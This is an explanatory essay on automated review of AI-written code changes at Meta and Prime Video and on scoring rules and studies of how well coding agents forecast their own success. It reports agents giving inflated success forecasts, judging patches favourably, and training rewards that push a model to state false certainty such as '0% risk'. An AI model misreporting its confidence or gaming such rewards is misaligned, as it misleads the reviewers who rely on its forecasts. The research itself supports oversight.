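Meta has since gone further and uses the score to decide which diffs can land with no human review at all. Adams and colleagues describe the system, called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review). One of its main sources of diffs is RACER, an AI tool that works from runbooks, which are stored prompts for one kind of job, such as deleting dead code. A RACER diff passes through these gates:

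1. **Track record.** Over the past 60 days, the runbook must have caused no production incidents, had few diffs reverted or rejected by humans, and landed some minimum number of diffs. Meta also keeps a list of banned runbooks and caps how many diffs each may land per day.
2. **Fixed exclusions.** Open-source code, code under financial-reporting rules and code that needs special review always go to a human.
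3. **Diff Risk Score.** For runbooks with a strong safety record, the safest 50% of diffs pass. For others, only the safest 20% do. Each organisation within Meta can set its own limits.
4. **Review by a language model.** The model reads the code and sorts each change into safe categories, such as formatting or removal of dead code, or risky ones, such as logic errors and security holes. Every change must be safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
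5. **Delay.** An approved diff waits for a while before it lands, and a human can still reject it.

The 60-day record is required only for RACER runbooks. Other tools that use a language model to make bulk changes don't need one but must pass the other checks. Tools that apply a fixed, fully specified transformation, such as reordering imports, need no check of each diff because Meta has already approved the transformation. For code written by humans, the default limit is the safest 5%, and the author must have a suitable role and belong to a team with an on-call rotation. Diffs that pass can land immediately and be reviewed by a human afterwards. Those that pass a stricter check can skip human review.

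A clean track record is stronger evidence of safety when it covers more diffs. A runbook that lands ten diffs a day will have landed 600 in 60 days. If each had a 0.5% chance of causing an incident, about three times the rate in the 2023 data, the runbook would still have a 5% chance of causing none. At 2,000 diffs a day, a clean record over the same period would rule out all but a tiny risk per diff. In both cases, the diffs from the last few days have had little time to cause incidents.

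The language-model gate depends on how well a model can tell good code from bad. Cuadron and Gupta tested this by giving ten models pairs of implementations, one correct and one wrong, written by the same agent for the same request. Seven of the models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong ones, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. These were hard cases, since an agent had submitted every implementation as finished. RADAR's reviewer has an easier task, because it mainly has to recognise routine edits and can send anything doubtful to a human. It might still approve the dropped column, because the diff looks much like removal of dead code.

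### What the low incident rate reflects

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that the revert rate for RADAR's diffs was one third of the rate for other diffs, and the incident rate was one fiftieth, but they don't publish the rates. They calculate RADAR's rates over all the diffs it reviewed, including those it didn't land. If none of those landed by another route, the rates per landed diff would be about 1.6 times as high.

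The fiftyfold difference between RADAR and human review is at least partly a selection effect, because RADAR lands only diffs it has chosen for being safe, and those it turns away join the comparison group. In the 2023 test data, the half of diffs that the best model ranked as riskier caused 88.5% of the incidents, and the safer half caused 11.5%. Both halves had been through Meta's ordinary process, so selection alone can produce a group with about one eighth the incident rate of the rest. RADAR selects much more strictly, with its exclusions, its preference for routine edits and its 5% limit for most human code.

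Selection would also help explain why reverts fell less than incidents. The Diff Risk Score predicts incidents, so the diffs it rates as low-risk should be especially unlikely to cause one. But developers also revert changes for other reasons, such as when they no longer want a feature or as a precaution.

Meta could measure the effect of human review by sending a random half of the diffs that pass every gate to human reviewers. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign diffs at random. They say safety held steady when Meta relaxed one Diff Risk Score limit from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, but their data can't show this because they report the same two ratios for the whole rollout, not separately for before and after the change. Nobody learns whether RADAR was right to stop the diffs that never land, either. The results do show that Meta can land hundreds of thousands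 of carefully chosen diffs without human review and still see far fewer incidents among them than among the rest.

### Prime Video's model

Prime Video also freezes deployments, for example around live football, and Kurup and colleagues wanted to freeze only the risky deployments. They collected 149 commits identified in incident reports as causes and 2,831 that had caused no incident, to match the 5% rate. Their model uses 28 features of the code change, such as its complexity and violations of coding style, and no information about the developer. They intend it to flag commits for human review without blocking them.

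The best version of the model flagged 78.8% of the harmful commits (its recall), or about 117 of 149. Of all the commits it flagged, 92.6% were harmful (its precision), and about nine were false alarms.

The model's 93% precision is far higher than Meta's one in 140, partly because harmful commits were about thirty times as common in the Prime Video data. At Meta's rate of 0.17%, the model's precision would fall to about 29% if its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same.

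Kurup and colleagues also tested their model differently. They divided their commits into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The model could therefore learn from commits made after the ones it was tested on, which tends to inflate accuracy. Abreu and colleagues avoided this by holding back a later period for testing.

The researchers also showed commits directly to a language model and asked it to judge their risk. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given six labelled examples, found nearly as many of the harmful commits (recall 0.779), but its precision was 0.157. It would have flagged about 740 of the 2,980 commits to find 116 harmful ones.

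It is not yet clear which features matter most. At Prime Video, code complexity features were the most useful, and the model did no worse without measures of the change's size. But when Rahman and colleagues predicted which of the agents' files somebody would later modify, a file's size and recent changes worked better (AUROC 0.78) than the code itself (0.70). Modification is a much broader event than an incident, so both results may be right.

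### These scores don't test the agent's claim

The Diff Risk Score, RADAR and the Prime Video model all score the change without testing what the agent said about it. Suppose two agents submit the same diff to drop the Name column, one claiming a 99% chance that nothing will break and the other 60%. Prime Video's model would give both diffs the same score because it uses only the code change. The score from Meta's model could change with a different title or test plan, but the model wouldn't compare either percentage with what happened later. When the export fails, the company learns that the change was harmful but has no record of which agent made the better forecast.

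RADAR's 60-day track record has the same gap, because it counts a runbook's incidents whether or not the agent warned of them. The language-model reviewer gives a confidence score, but it is a different model from the one that wrote the code. Adams and colleagues also don't report how often diffs with a confidence score of 8 out of 10 turn out well.

Meta and Amazon already trace incidents to individual changes, so they could grade an agent's claims if they also recorded the probabilities it gave. They could then compare the agent's forecasts with the risk scores for the same changes. An agent that has read the code and run the tests should have more information about its change than a model given only the diff. If its forecasts are still no more accurate than the risk scores, a reviewer has little reason to consult them.

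## How do proper scoring rules grade a claim about the future?

The formula for grading an agent's forecasts matters most in training, because the agent will learn whatever raises its reward. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

### Three scores for one forecast

Let p be the risk of harm that the agent states, so "95% safe" means p = 0.05. Let y be the outcome, which is 1 if the change turns out harmful and 0 if it doesn't. Three proper scoring rules are in common use:

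- **The Brier score** is (p − y)². A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1.
- **The logarithmic score**, or log score, uses only the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. Written as a loss, it is −ln(p) after a harmful change and −ln(1 − p) after a harmless one. A perfect forecast scores 0, and there is no upper limit.
- **The spherical score** takes the same probability and divides it by √(p² + (1 − p)²). Here higher is better, with 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for the worst.

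The table shows how three forecasts would score. The first number in each cell applies if the change is harmless, and the second if it is harmful.

| Stated risk | Brier score | Log loss | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 / 0.998 | 0.001 / 6.91 | 1.000 / 0.001 |
| 5% | 0.0025 / 0.90 | 0.05 / 3.00 | 0.999 / 0.05 |
| 40% | 0.16 / 0.36 | 0.51 / 0.92 | 0.83 / 0.55 |

If the finance export fails after an agent drops the Name column, a stated 40% risk of failure scores far better than a stated 5% risk under all three rules. The rules differ more in how they treat near-certainty. After a failure, lowering the stated risk from 5% to 0.1% makes the Brier score only slightly worse but more than doubles the log loss. A stated risk of exactly 0% would make the log loss infinite, so in practice researchers clip the forecasts. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel,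 Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) restrict every forecast to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which limits the log loss to about 6.9.

### Why the true probability scores best

Suppose the chance of harm is q and the agent reports p. Its expected Brier score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The agent's report has no effect on the second term, and the first is zero only when p = q. Honest reporting therefore gives the best expected score, and a dishonest report costs the square of its distance from the truth. (The proof assumes that q stays the same whatever the agent reports, which fails if the report decides whether the team merges the change.)

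The difference has to be squared. If the score were the plain distance between p and y, the expected loss would be q + p(1 − 2q). When the risk q is below 50%, that loss shrinks as p falls, so an agent facing a 30% risk would do best to report 0%.

In the proof, q is the probability that the agent's evidence supports. An agent that doesn't know about the finance export might honestly put the risk at 2%, when a colleague who does know would say 60%. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a forecaster's shortfall into two parts, both of which a proper score penalizes. The information gap, as in this example, is what the forecaster loses by not having found the relevant evidence, and the reporting gap is what it loses by misstating what its evidence supports.

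Propriety is also only a statement about averages. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of a die. The right forecast for a six is one in six, but whenever a six comes up, a forecast of 100% earns more. To see how much this luck disturbs training, Levy took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and trained a small language model on them in three ways:

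- When the reward measured how far the model's answer was from the correct one, the model got about 75% of the problems right after 512 examples.
- When Levy treated each correct answer as a percentage, drew a random yes or no with that probability, and scored the model against the draw, it got about 65% right.
- When the reward depended only on the format of the answer, it got about 67.5% right.

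On average, then, the model trained on random outcomes did no better than one trained with a reward that contained no information about the answers. Levy believes that training on single outcomes can work but needs far more data.

### When only one change in fifty is harmful

The choice of rule matters more because harmful changes are rare. Suppose 2% of a team's changes are harmful. One agent reports a 2% risk for every change, and a second reports 0%. A third can partly distinguish riskier changes from safer ones, and correctly assigns a 15% risk to a tenth of them and 0.56% to the rest, which still averages 2%.

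| Forecasts | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss, clipped at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% for every change | 0.0196 | 0.098 |
| 0% for every change | 0.0200 | 0.139 |
| 15% for a tenth, 0.56% for the rest | 0.0177 | 0.073 |

The Brier score barely penalizes the second agent's false certainty. On average, the second agent scores worse by only 0.0004, the squared distance between 2% and 0%, as in the proof. This difference is hard to detect in practice, because the second agent scores better by 0.0004 on every harmless change and worse by 0.0396 on every harmful one. Over 100 changes, the two agents tie if exactly one change is harmful, and the second agent wins if none is. There is a 40% chance that at most one change is harmful, so a team that compared the agents on 100 changes could easily conclude that "0% risk" was at least as good a forecast.

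The second agent's log loss is 42% higher than the first's, while its Brier score is 2% higher. The gaps differ because the Brier score penalizes a small error equally at every probability, whereas the log score's penalty is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at a risk of 50% and 51 at a risk of 2%.

Clipping takes away some of this advantage. If a team clips forecasts at 0.1%, every forecast below that level gets the same score, and many changes may well be that safe, since only 0.17% of the diffs in Meta's data caused a severe incident. A worse safeguard is to leave the forecast alone but never count the probability of the actual outcome as less than 0.1%. Ye and colleagues prove that this version of the log score isn't proper. If the true risk is 0.05%, reporting 0% earns the same score as reporting 0.05% when harm occurs, and a slightly higher score when it doesn't.

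The third agent shows the value of discrimination. Its Brier score is 0.0019 better than the first agent's, a gain nearly five times what the second agent lost through false certainty. The first agent has no reporting gap, since 2% is the correct risk for someone who can't tell the changes apart, so its whole shortfall is an information gap.

These scores are hard to interpret without the base rate. If 2% of actions go wrong, an agent can get a Brier score of 0.02 by giving every action a 0% chance of going wrong. The score from always forecasting the base rate r, which is r(1 − r), is therefore a better comparison than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

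### How many claims it takes to check a small risk

Suppose an agent labels some changes "1% risk" and others "2% risk", and the team wants to know whether the second group is more dangerous. By the usual standards (a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting a real one), the team needs about 2,300 resolved claims in each group. It should then expect about 23 harmful changes in the first group and 46 in the second. Chance alone typically shifts the difference between the counts by about 8, so an expected gap of 23 is just large enough to detect reliably.

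A team that merged 50 changes a week, half in each group, would need nearly two years to collect 4,600 claims, plus the outcome window. Larger differences take far fewer claims to confirm. For the third agent's groups, with risks of 15% and 0.56%, fewer than 100 claims in each would usually be enough. A team can therefore find out fairly soon whether an agent recognises its dangerous changes, but may never learn whether a change the agent called 99% safe should have been rated 98%.

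### Adding a confidence score to a reward for correctness

Much of the reinforcement learning behind current language models uses a simpler reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, argue that this encourages overconfident guessing. Suppose a developer asks a model which job still reads the Name column, and the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. Guessing gets an average reward of 0.3, while saying it doesn't know gets 0. If the model also states its confidence, it gets the same reward whether it says 100% or an honest 30%.

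Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), asks for an answer together with a confidence s and subtracts a Brier term. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

c − (s − c)²

An answer given with full confidence scores 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. For the guess with a 30% chance of being right, claiming 100% confidence now averages −0.4, while claiming 30% averages 0.09.

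The Brier term gives the model no incentive to choose worse answers. If an answer has probability a of being right, the proof above shows that the best confidence is s = a. The expected reward is then a − a(1 − a) = a², which increases with a, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its confidence honestly.

Without the correctness term, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence in it. Log loss creates the same problem even with the correctness term, because its penalty has no upper limit. If log loss replaced the Brier term, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported at 50% confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while the certainly wrong answer would score 0. The wrong answer would score higher on average whenever the model's best answer had less than about a 65%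 chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model. They trained it on 20,000 questions from the HotpotQA dataset. Each question requires facts from several paragraphs, and the researchers removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They also trained separate models on math problems.

| Test questions | Reward in training | Accuracy | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
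|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Six unfamiliar datasets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Six unfamiliar datasets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.17 | 0.10 |

On HotpotQA, the correctness-only model scored the same as it would have by claiming 100% confidence every time. It was wrong on 37% of the questions, its Brier score and calibration error were both 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. RLCR raised the AUROC to 0.69 with almost no loss of accuracy.

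The improvement came mostly from the reward. RLCR models also write an analysis of their uncertainty before stating a confidence, but having the correctness-only model do the same lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without the analysis had an error of 0.09.

As an alternative to RLCR, the researchers trained a second model to judge the correctness-only model's answers. On familiar questions it did nearly as well as RLCR, with a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA. On mathematics it separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67), but this approach requires running two models.

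On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR's confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average. All of these questions also had an answer key, so the reward could be computed immediately. The next section covers how well agents judge their chances on longer software tasks.

### Five scoring rules as training rewards

In theory, any proper rule should lead a model to the same honest forecasts. Turtel and colleagues tested this by training GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with five rules. They used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing, all drawn from news stories, and each question asked whether some event would happen within 7 to 90 days. For each training question, the model made eight forecasts from articles published before a cutoff date and received a reward for each forecast based on what later happened.

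Besides the Brier, log and spherical scores, they used two rules from a family that lets the designer choose the risk levels at which errors count most. Beta(2,8) weights errors most heavily at risks near 12.5%, and Beta(8,8) at risks near 50%.

| Reward | Brier score | Log loss | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
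| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| Untrained model | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

Training with each of the five rules produced better forecasts than the untrained model's. The events happened in 28.5% of the test questions, so always forecasting that rate would have scored 0.204. The log rule gave the best calibration. Beta(8,8) gave clearly the worst, probably because it penalizes errors only lightly at low probabilities, where many of the forecasts lie.

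The smaller differences may be due to chance, since each row comes from a single training run. When the researchers trained the log and Brier models three times each, the average Brier scores were 0.1651 and 0.1662, and the two models' ranges overlapped. Both models averaged 0.7395 in AUROC, which erased the Brier model's lead. The log model kept its advantage in calibration (an average error of 0.043 against 0.066), but one of its three runs was no better than a typical Brier run.

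A statistical breakdown of the errors showed a more consistent difference across the three runs. The Brier-trained models' forecasts contained more information about the outcomes, while the log-trained models' forecasts had less random variation. Random variation is fairly easy to reduce. Taking the median of five forecasts from each model lowered its Brier score by 0.003 to 0.007, about as much as switching between most of the rules would change it.

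The arithmetic for a 2% risk suggests that the log rule's advantage would be greater for events as rare as harmful code changes, but the comparison didn't include events that rare.

### How training can distort the incentive

A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only if the training method does not distort its rewards. GRPO adjusts the rewards in two steps. It first subtracts the group's average, which Ye and colleagues prove is harmless. In a group of eight, this makes the average training step an eighth smaller but does not change its direction. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which can reverse the direction because the spread of the rewards depends on the outcome.

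Suppose an agent makes two forecasts about one finished change whose true risk is 2%, one an honest 2% and the other 0%. The reward is the negative Brier score. The table shows the honest forecast's advantage, which is its reward after GRPO's adjustments.

| Outcome | Probability | Subtraction only | Subtraction and division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 98% | −0.0002 | −1 |
| Harmful | 2% | +0.0198 | +1 |
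| Average | | +0.0002 | −0.96 |

Without the division, the honest forecast loses slightly in most cases but gains enough in the rare harmful one to score better on average. As *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, dividing in a group of two preserves only which reward was higher. All wins and losses then count equally, and because the honest forecast loses 98% of the time, training pushes the agent strongly towards forecasting 0%.

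Larger groups don't solve the problem. Ye and colleagues show that, in a large group, the division has the same effect as dividing each outcome's true probability by the spread of the rewards under that outcome, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. When forecasts cluster near 2%, their Brier scores vary about 49 times as much after a harmful change as after a harmless one. Training therefore pulls the agent's forecast towards about 0.04% when the true risk is 2%. As its forecasts fall, the imbalance grows and the target falls further. For risks above 50%, the same process pushes forecasts towards 100%.

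Bereket and Leskovec (2025) observed this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, using a simulation with 20 categories of question, each with its own true rate of "yes" answers. They used standard GRPO and the log score to train a very simple model that could state any whole percentage from 1 to 99. It ended up stating 1% for every category with a true rate below 50% and 99% for every category above. Its calibration error was 0.239, which fell to 0.002 when they removed the division. They then trained a language model to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. Its calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

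In the gene experiment, the division made the forecasts too extreme but hardly changed accuracy (67% with the division and 68% without), because accuracy treats each forecast as a yes or no and ignores how extreme it is. A team that monitored only accuracy would miss the problem. Bereket and Leskovec trained only with the log score, but Ye and colleagues later found the same pattern with both the log and Brier scores, using a larger model and real events. Levy's experiments with random outcomes also used the division. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets this and says it weakens those results.

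A KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving away from its original behaviour during training, can also interfere with learning to forecast. Developers often add one to protect the model's other abilities. Turtel and colleagues leave it out because training would otherwise have to balance forecast quality against staying close to the original behaviour.

With rare events, even a small penalty can outweigh the Brier score. Suppose the true risk is 2%, and the original model says 5% in nine attempts out of ten and 2% in the tenth. Saying 5% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0009. With a penalty coefficient of 0.001, the model that best balances the score against the penalty would still say 5% in 79% of its attempts. Under the log score, the wrong forecast worsens the expected score by 0.012, and with the same penalty the model would almost never say 5%. This fits the gene experiment,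 where Bereket and Leskovec used the log score with the same penalty coefficient and still got well-calibrated forecasts once they had removed the division. Their data were also balanced between strong and weak effects, so a wrong forecast was easier to detect than it would be among code changes that are nearly all harmless.

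## How accurately do agents forecast the success of their own work?

Before training agents to forecast, it makes sense to check how well they do when simply asked. Kaddour and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 random tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. Each task requires a substantial change to a real software project (107 lines across four files on average), and the change succeeds if it passes the tests. GPT solved 35% of the tasks, Claude 27% and Gemini 22%.

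### Forecasts before, during and after the work

For each task, one agent did the work and separate agents built on the same model estimated its chance of success. None of these forecasters could see the test results, and they differed in what they knew:

- **Before the work**, the forecaster read the task and the code but could not run anything.
- **During the work**, it read the record of the attempt at the points where a quarter, half and three quarters of the steps were complete.
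- **After the work**, it reviewed the finished patch.
- **After the work, looking for bugs**, it reviewed the same patch with instructions to find flaws before giving a number.

Each cell in the table shows the average forecast, the AUROC and the expected calibration error.

| Forecast | GPT (solved 35%) | Gemini (solved 22%) | Claude (solved 27%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% / 0.62 / 0.35 | 99% / 0.53 / 0.77 | 64% / 0.64 / 0.38 |
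| After the work | 73% / 0.58 / 0.42 | 77% / 0.51 / 0.66 | 61% / 0.55 / 0.37 |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% / 0.55 / 0.30 | 62% / 0.57 / 0.53 | 47% / 0.64 / 0.24 |

Every average forecast was far too high. Gemini's ordinary reviewers put the chance of success at 77% on average, but only 22% of the patches worked. All nine sets of forecasts would have had a better Brier score if the agent had answered 50% every time. Agents were also much more likely to be overconfident than underconfident. Of the forecasts for failed tasks, 62% were at 70% or above, while only 11% of those for solved tasks were below 30%.

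Forecasts of success fell as the work progressed. Claude's average fell from 58% at the first checkpoint to 17% at the last, and GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. Kaddour and colleagues call this decline "cold feet". The decline was almost useless for predicting success, because confidence fell about as much in attempts that succeeded as in attempts that failed. When Claude's reviewers saw the finished patches, their average went back up to 61%.

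In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found a different trend on SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark. They asked the agent doing the work to forecast its success after every tool call, and all the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. The trends may differ because agents judge their own unfinished work more favorably than an outside reader does, but the two studies also used different models. Only four of the ten models Barkan and colleagues tested could tell successes from failures significantly better after finishing than at the first step.

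Some newer models are still overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that in a question-answering test, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open mathematical conjectures. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved 10%. The estimates still had an AUROC of 0.71, so they were useful for choosing which conjectures to try first.

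### Why more information can make a forecast worse

For all three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested, forecasts made before the work had a higher AUROC than ordinary reviews made afterwards. This is odd, because the reviewer has more information, and a reviewer that used it well would ignore whatever didn't help. The difference may be partly due to chance, since it wasn't significant for any single model. GPT's 95% confidence interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

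If the effect is real, the most likely explanation is that a reasonable-looking patch distracts the reviewer from what makes the task hard. In one case, an agent's patch failed on a task that asked for support for a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. The forecaster that saw only the task had put the chance of success at 45%, because the agent would have to supply the exact name of an internal setting without being able to look it up. The reviewer, which saw a tidy patch whose logic seemed sound, had put it at 82%.

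*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests another cause, that agents tend to justify actions they have already committed to. That could explain Barkan and colleagues' result, but the reviewers in the other study hadn't written the patches they judged. They might still have favoured work by their own model, so Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini judge each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT rated its own patches 23 percentage points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Favouritism can't be the main cause, because both judges were overconfident about both sets of patches.

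Asking the reviewer to look for bugs gave the best calibration for all three models. In one task, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another function would still leave the new field out of the response, and gave the fix a 25% chance. The fix failed. Bug-hunting reviews cost more, at $0.52 per task against $0.23.

But lowering every forecast also improves calibration when most attempts fail, even if the reviewer has found nothing. This seems to be what happened with GPT, whose forecasts fell by 12 points for patches that failed and 11 for patches that worked. Rescaling GPT's ordinary forecasts with a simple formula to match past outcomes gave a calibration error of 0.01, against 0.30 for the bug hunt. Claude's forecasts fell by 16 points for patches that failed and 8 for patches that worked, and Gemini's by 18 and 5, which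 suggests that their reviewers found real flaws. With only 100 tasks, neither model's difference was statistically significant.

Rescaling is limited too, because it can't add information to a forecast. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that rescaling greatly reduced the Brier scores of models writing code, but the rescaled forecasts were hardly better than always predicting the average pass rate.

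### Training a confidence at every step

RLCR, described in the previous section, trains a model's confidence in a single answer. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, extends the idea to attempts with many steps. At each step the agent chooses an action and states, from 0 to 100, how confident it is that the whole attempt will succeed. When the attempt ends, every step in it is scored against the final outcome. With s for the stated confidence and c for the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), one version of the reward for a step is:

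1 − (s − c)² + 0.4s(1 − s) + 0.2f

The first part is the Brier score turned into a reward. The middle part is largest at 50% and discourages the agent from always answering 0 or 100. The last part adds 0.2 if the agent wrote its confidence in the requested format (f = 1).

In live training, the agent made six attempts at each task. The advantage of a step was the sum of two differences:

(outcome − group's average outcome) + (reward − group's average reward)

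This version leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which can push forecasts towards 0% and 100%. It also lets the agent learn from a group in which all six attempts fail. The equal outcomes cancel out, but a step where the agent forecast a 10% chance of success still gets a higher reward than one where it forecast 60%, so the agent learns that this task usually fails.

Because of the middle part, the reward is no longer a proper scoring rule. If the true chance of success is 5%, the agent does best by stating about 18%. This may help explain why an agent trained with this version stated 16% on average, when only about 5% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. Two other versions instead rewarded confidences that differed from the group's average, and agents trained with them stated about 8%.

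Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, in three simulated environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), text adventures (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). Training on recorded attempts raised the AUROC of the stated confidence from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. The 10% of steps with the highest confidence had a success rate about 4.3 times the average.

The exact formula for the confidence reward mattered little. In WebShop, six different formulas gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, too close to tell apart, while training without a confidence reward gave 0.56. One of the six used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which is not a proper scoring rule. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it wouldn't show whether that reward had made them too extreme.

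In live training on household tasks, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent solved about as many tasks as before. As Hathidara points out, much of this improvement came from the agent learning that success is rare. After training, the Brier score over all steps was between 0.044 and 0.054, about the same as for a constant forecast of the average success rate.

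### Easy tasks, late steps and real foresight

Suppose an agent puts its chance of success at 80% at a step in a successful attempt and at 30% at a step in a failed one. The successful attempt got the higher forecast, but this doesn't show that the agent noticed the other attempt going wrong. The first task may have been easier, or the 30% may have come from a later step.

Late steps are a giveaway because failed attempts run longer. Before training, 20% of the household attempts succeeded, but only 6% of all steps belonged to a successful attempt. An agent that merely lowered its confidence as the steps went by would therefore seem to foresee failure. For the recorded attempts, Hathidara checked this by predicting success from only the step's position and the length of the agent's output:

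| AUROC | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Position and length only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Trained confidence, with the effect of position and length removed | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

In two of the three environments, position and length alone predicted success better than the trained confidence did. Training still helped, since the confidence stayed above chance after Hathidara removed the effects of position and length. Before training, the same adjustment left the confidence near chance (0.48 to 0.53).

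The recordings contained only one attempt per task, so they couldn't separate an easy task from a promising attempt. The live experiments could, because the agent tried each task several times. The next table gives the results for household tasks, with a range for the four versions of the reward:

| What the AUROC compares | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Any steps, first three steps of each attempt | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
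| Average confidence for each task, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Attempts at the same task and the same step number, all steps | 0.633 | 0.607–0.685 |

The agent mainly got better at recognising early which tasks it would fail. The AUROC of its first-step confidence across tasks, measured before the environment had responded, rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. That confidence was no better than chance at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task. Hathidara had chosen in advance to use the same-task comparison over the first three steps as the main test, and none of the four rewards improved the result. Few tasks had both successes and failures, so the experiment could have missed a small gain.

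In TextWorld, training raised the same-task AUROC over the first three steps by 0.07 on the tasks that allowed a direct comparison. But the trained agent's overall AUROC was only 0.506, lower than the 0.517 reached by an agent rewarded just for using the right format. Each live result also comes from a single training run.

A model such as Meta's Diff Risk Score can already show a reviewer which kinds of change tend to fail. The agent could add knowledge of how its own attempt went, but the training did little to elicit it.

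*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that AUROC, as usually measured, can be high even when a predictor can't distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task. In the paper's example, an agent solves one task in nine of ten attempts and another in only one of ten. A predictor that uses only these two success rates, and no information about individual attempts, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts but 0.50 within each task. In the paper's data, more than 99.9% of the comparisons used to calculate an overall AUROC were between attempts at different tasks or by different models.

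The researchers then tested several methods of predicting failure from the first few steps of real attempts. Among attempts at the same task, most methods had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.55, where 0.50 is chance. In one large collection of coding attempts, the AUROC rose from 0.51 after one step to 0.60 after ten. Failures by stronger agents were harder to predict. Among 17 models, the AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.50 for the two strongest. In the researchers' simulations, stopping attempts early saved enough computation to be worthwhile only when the AUROC was about 0.84 or higher.

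Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, got much better results by using other attempts at the same task. Given about 33 attempts with known outcomes, simple classifiers separated successes from failures among the remaining attempts with AUROCs of up to 0.95. This suits reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at one task, and Gill and colleagues used a related method to cut the computation needed for training by up to 47%. A team drops the Name column only once, so it has no earlier attempts to learn from.

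### Reading success from a model's internal state

A model may also contain information about its chances of success that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Before any training, Hathidara could predict success in the recorded attempts better from how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next words (AUROC 0.67 to 0.81) than from its stated confidence.

Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, examined the internal representations of agents. A language model represents each word or part of a word it processes as a long list of numbers. A probe is a small model trained to predict something from these numbers. One of the researchers' two methods summarises how the numbers change over an attempt. The other averages the numbers from the end of each action and uses the result to predict whether the attempt will succeed.

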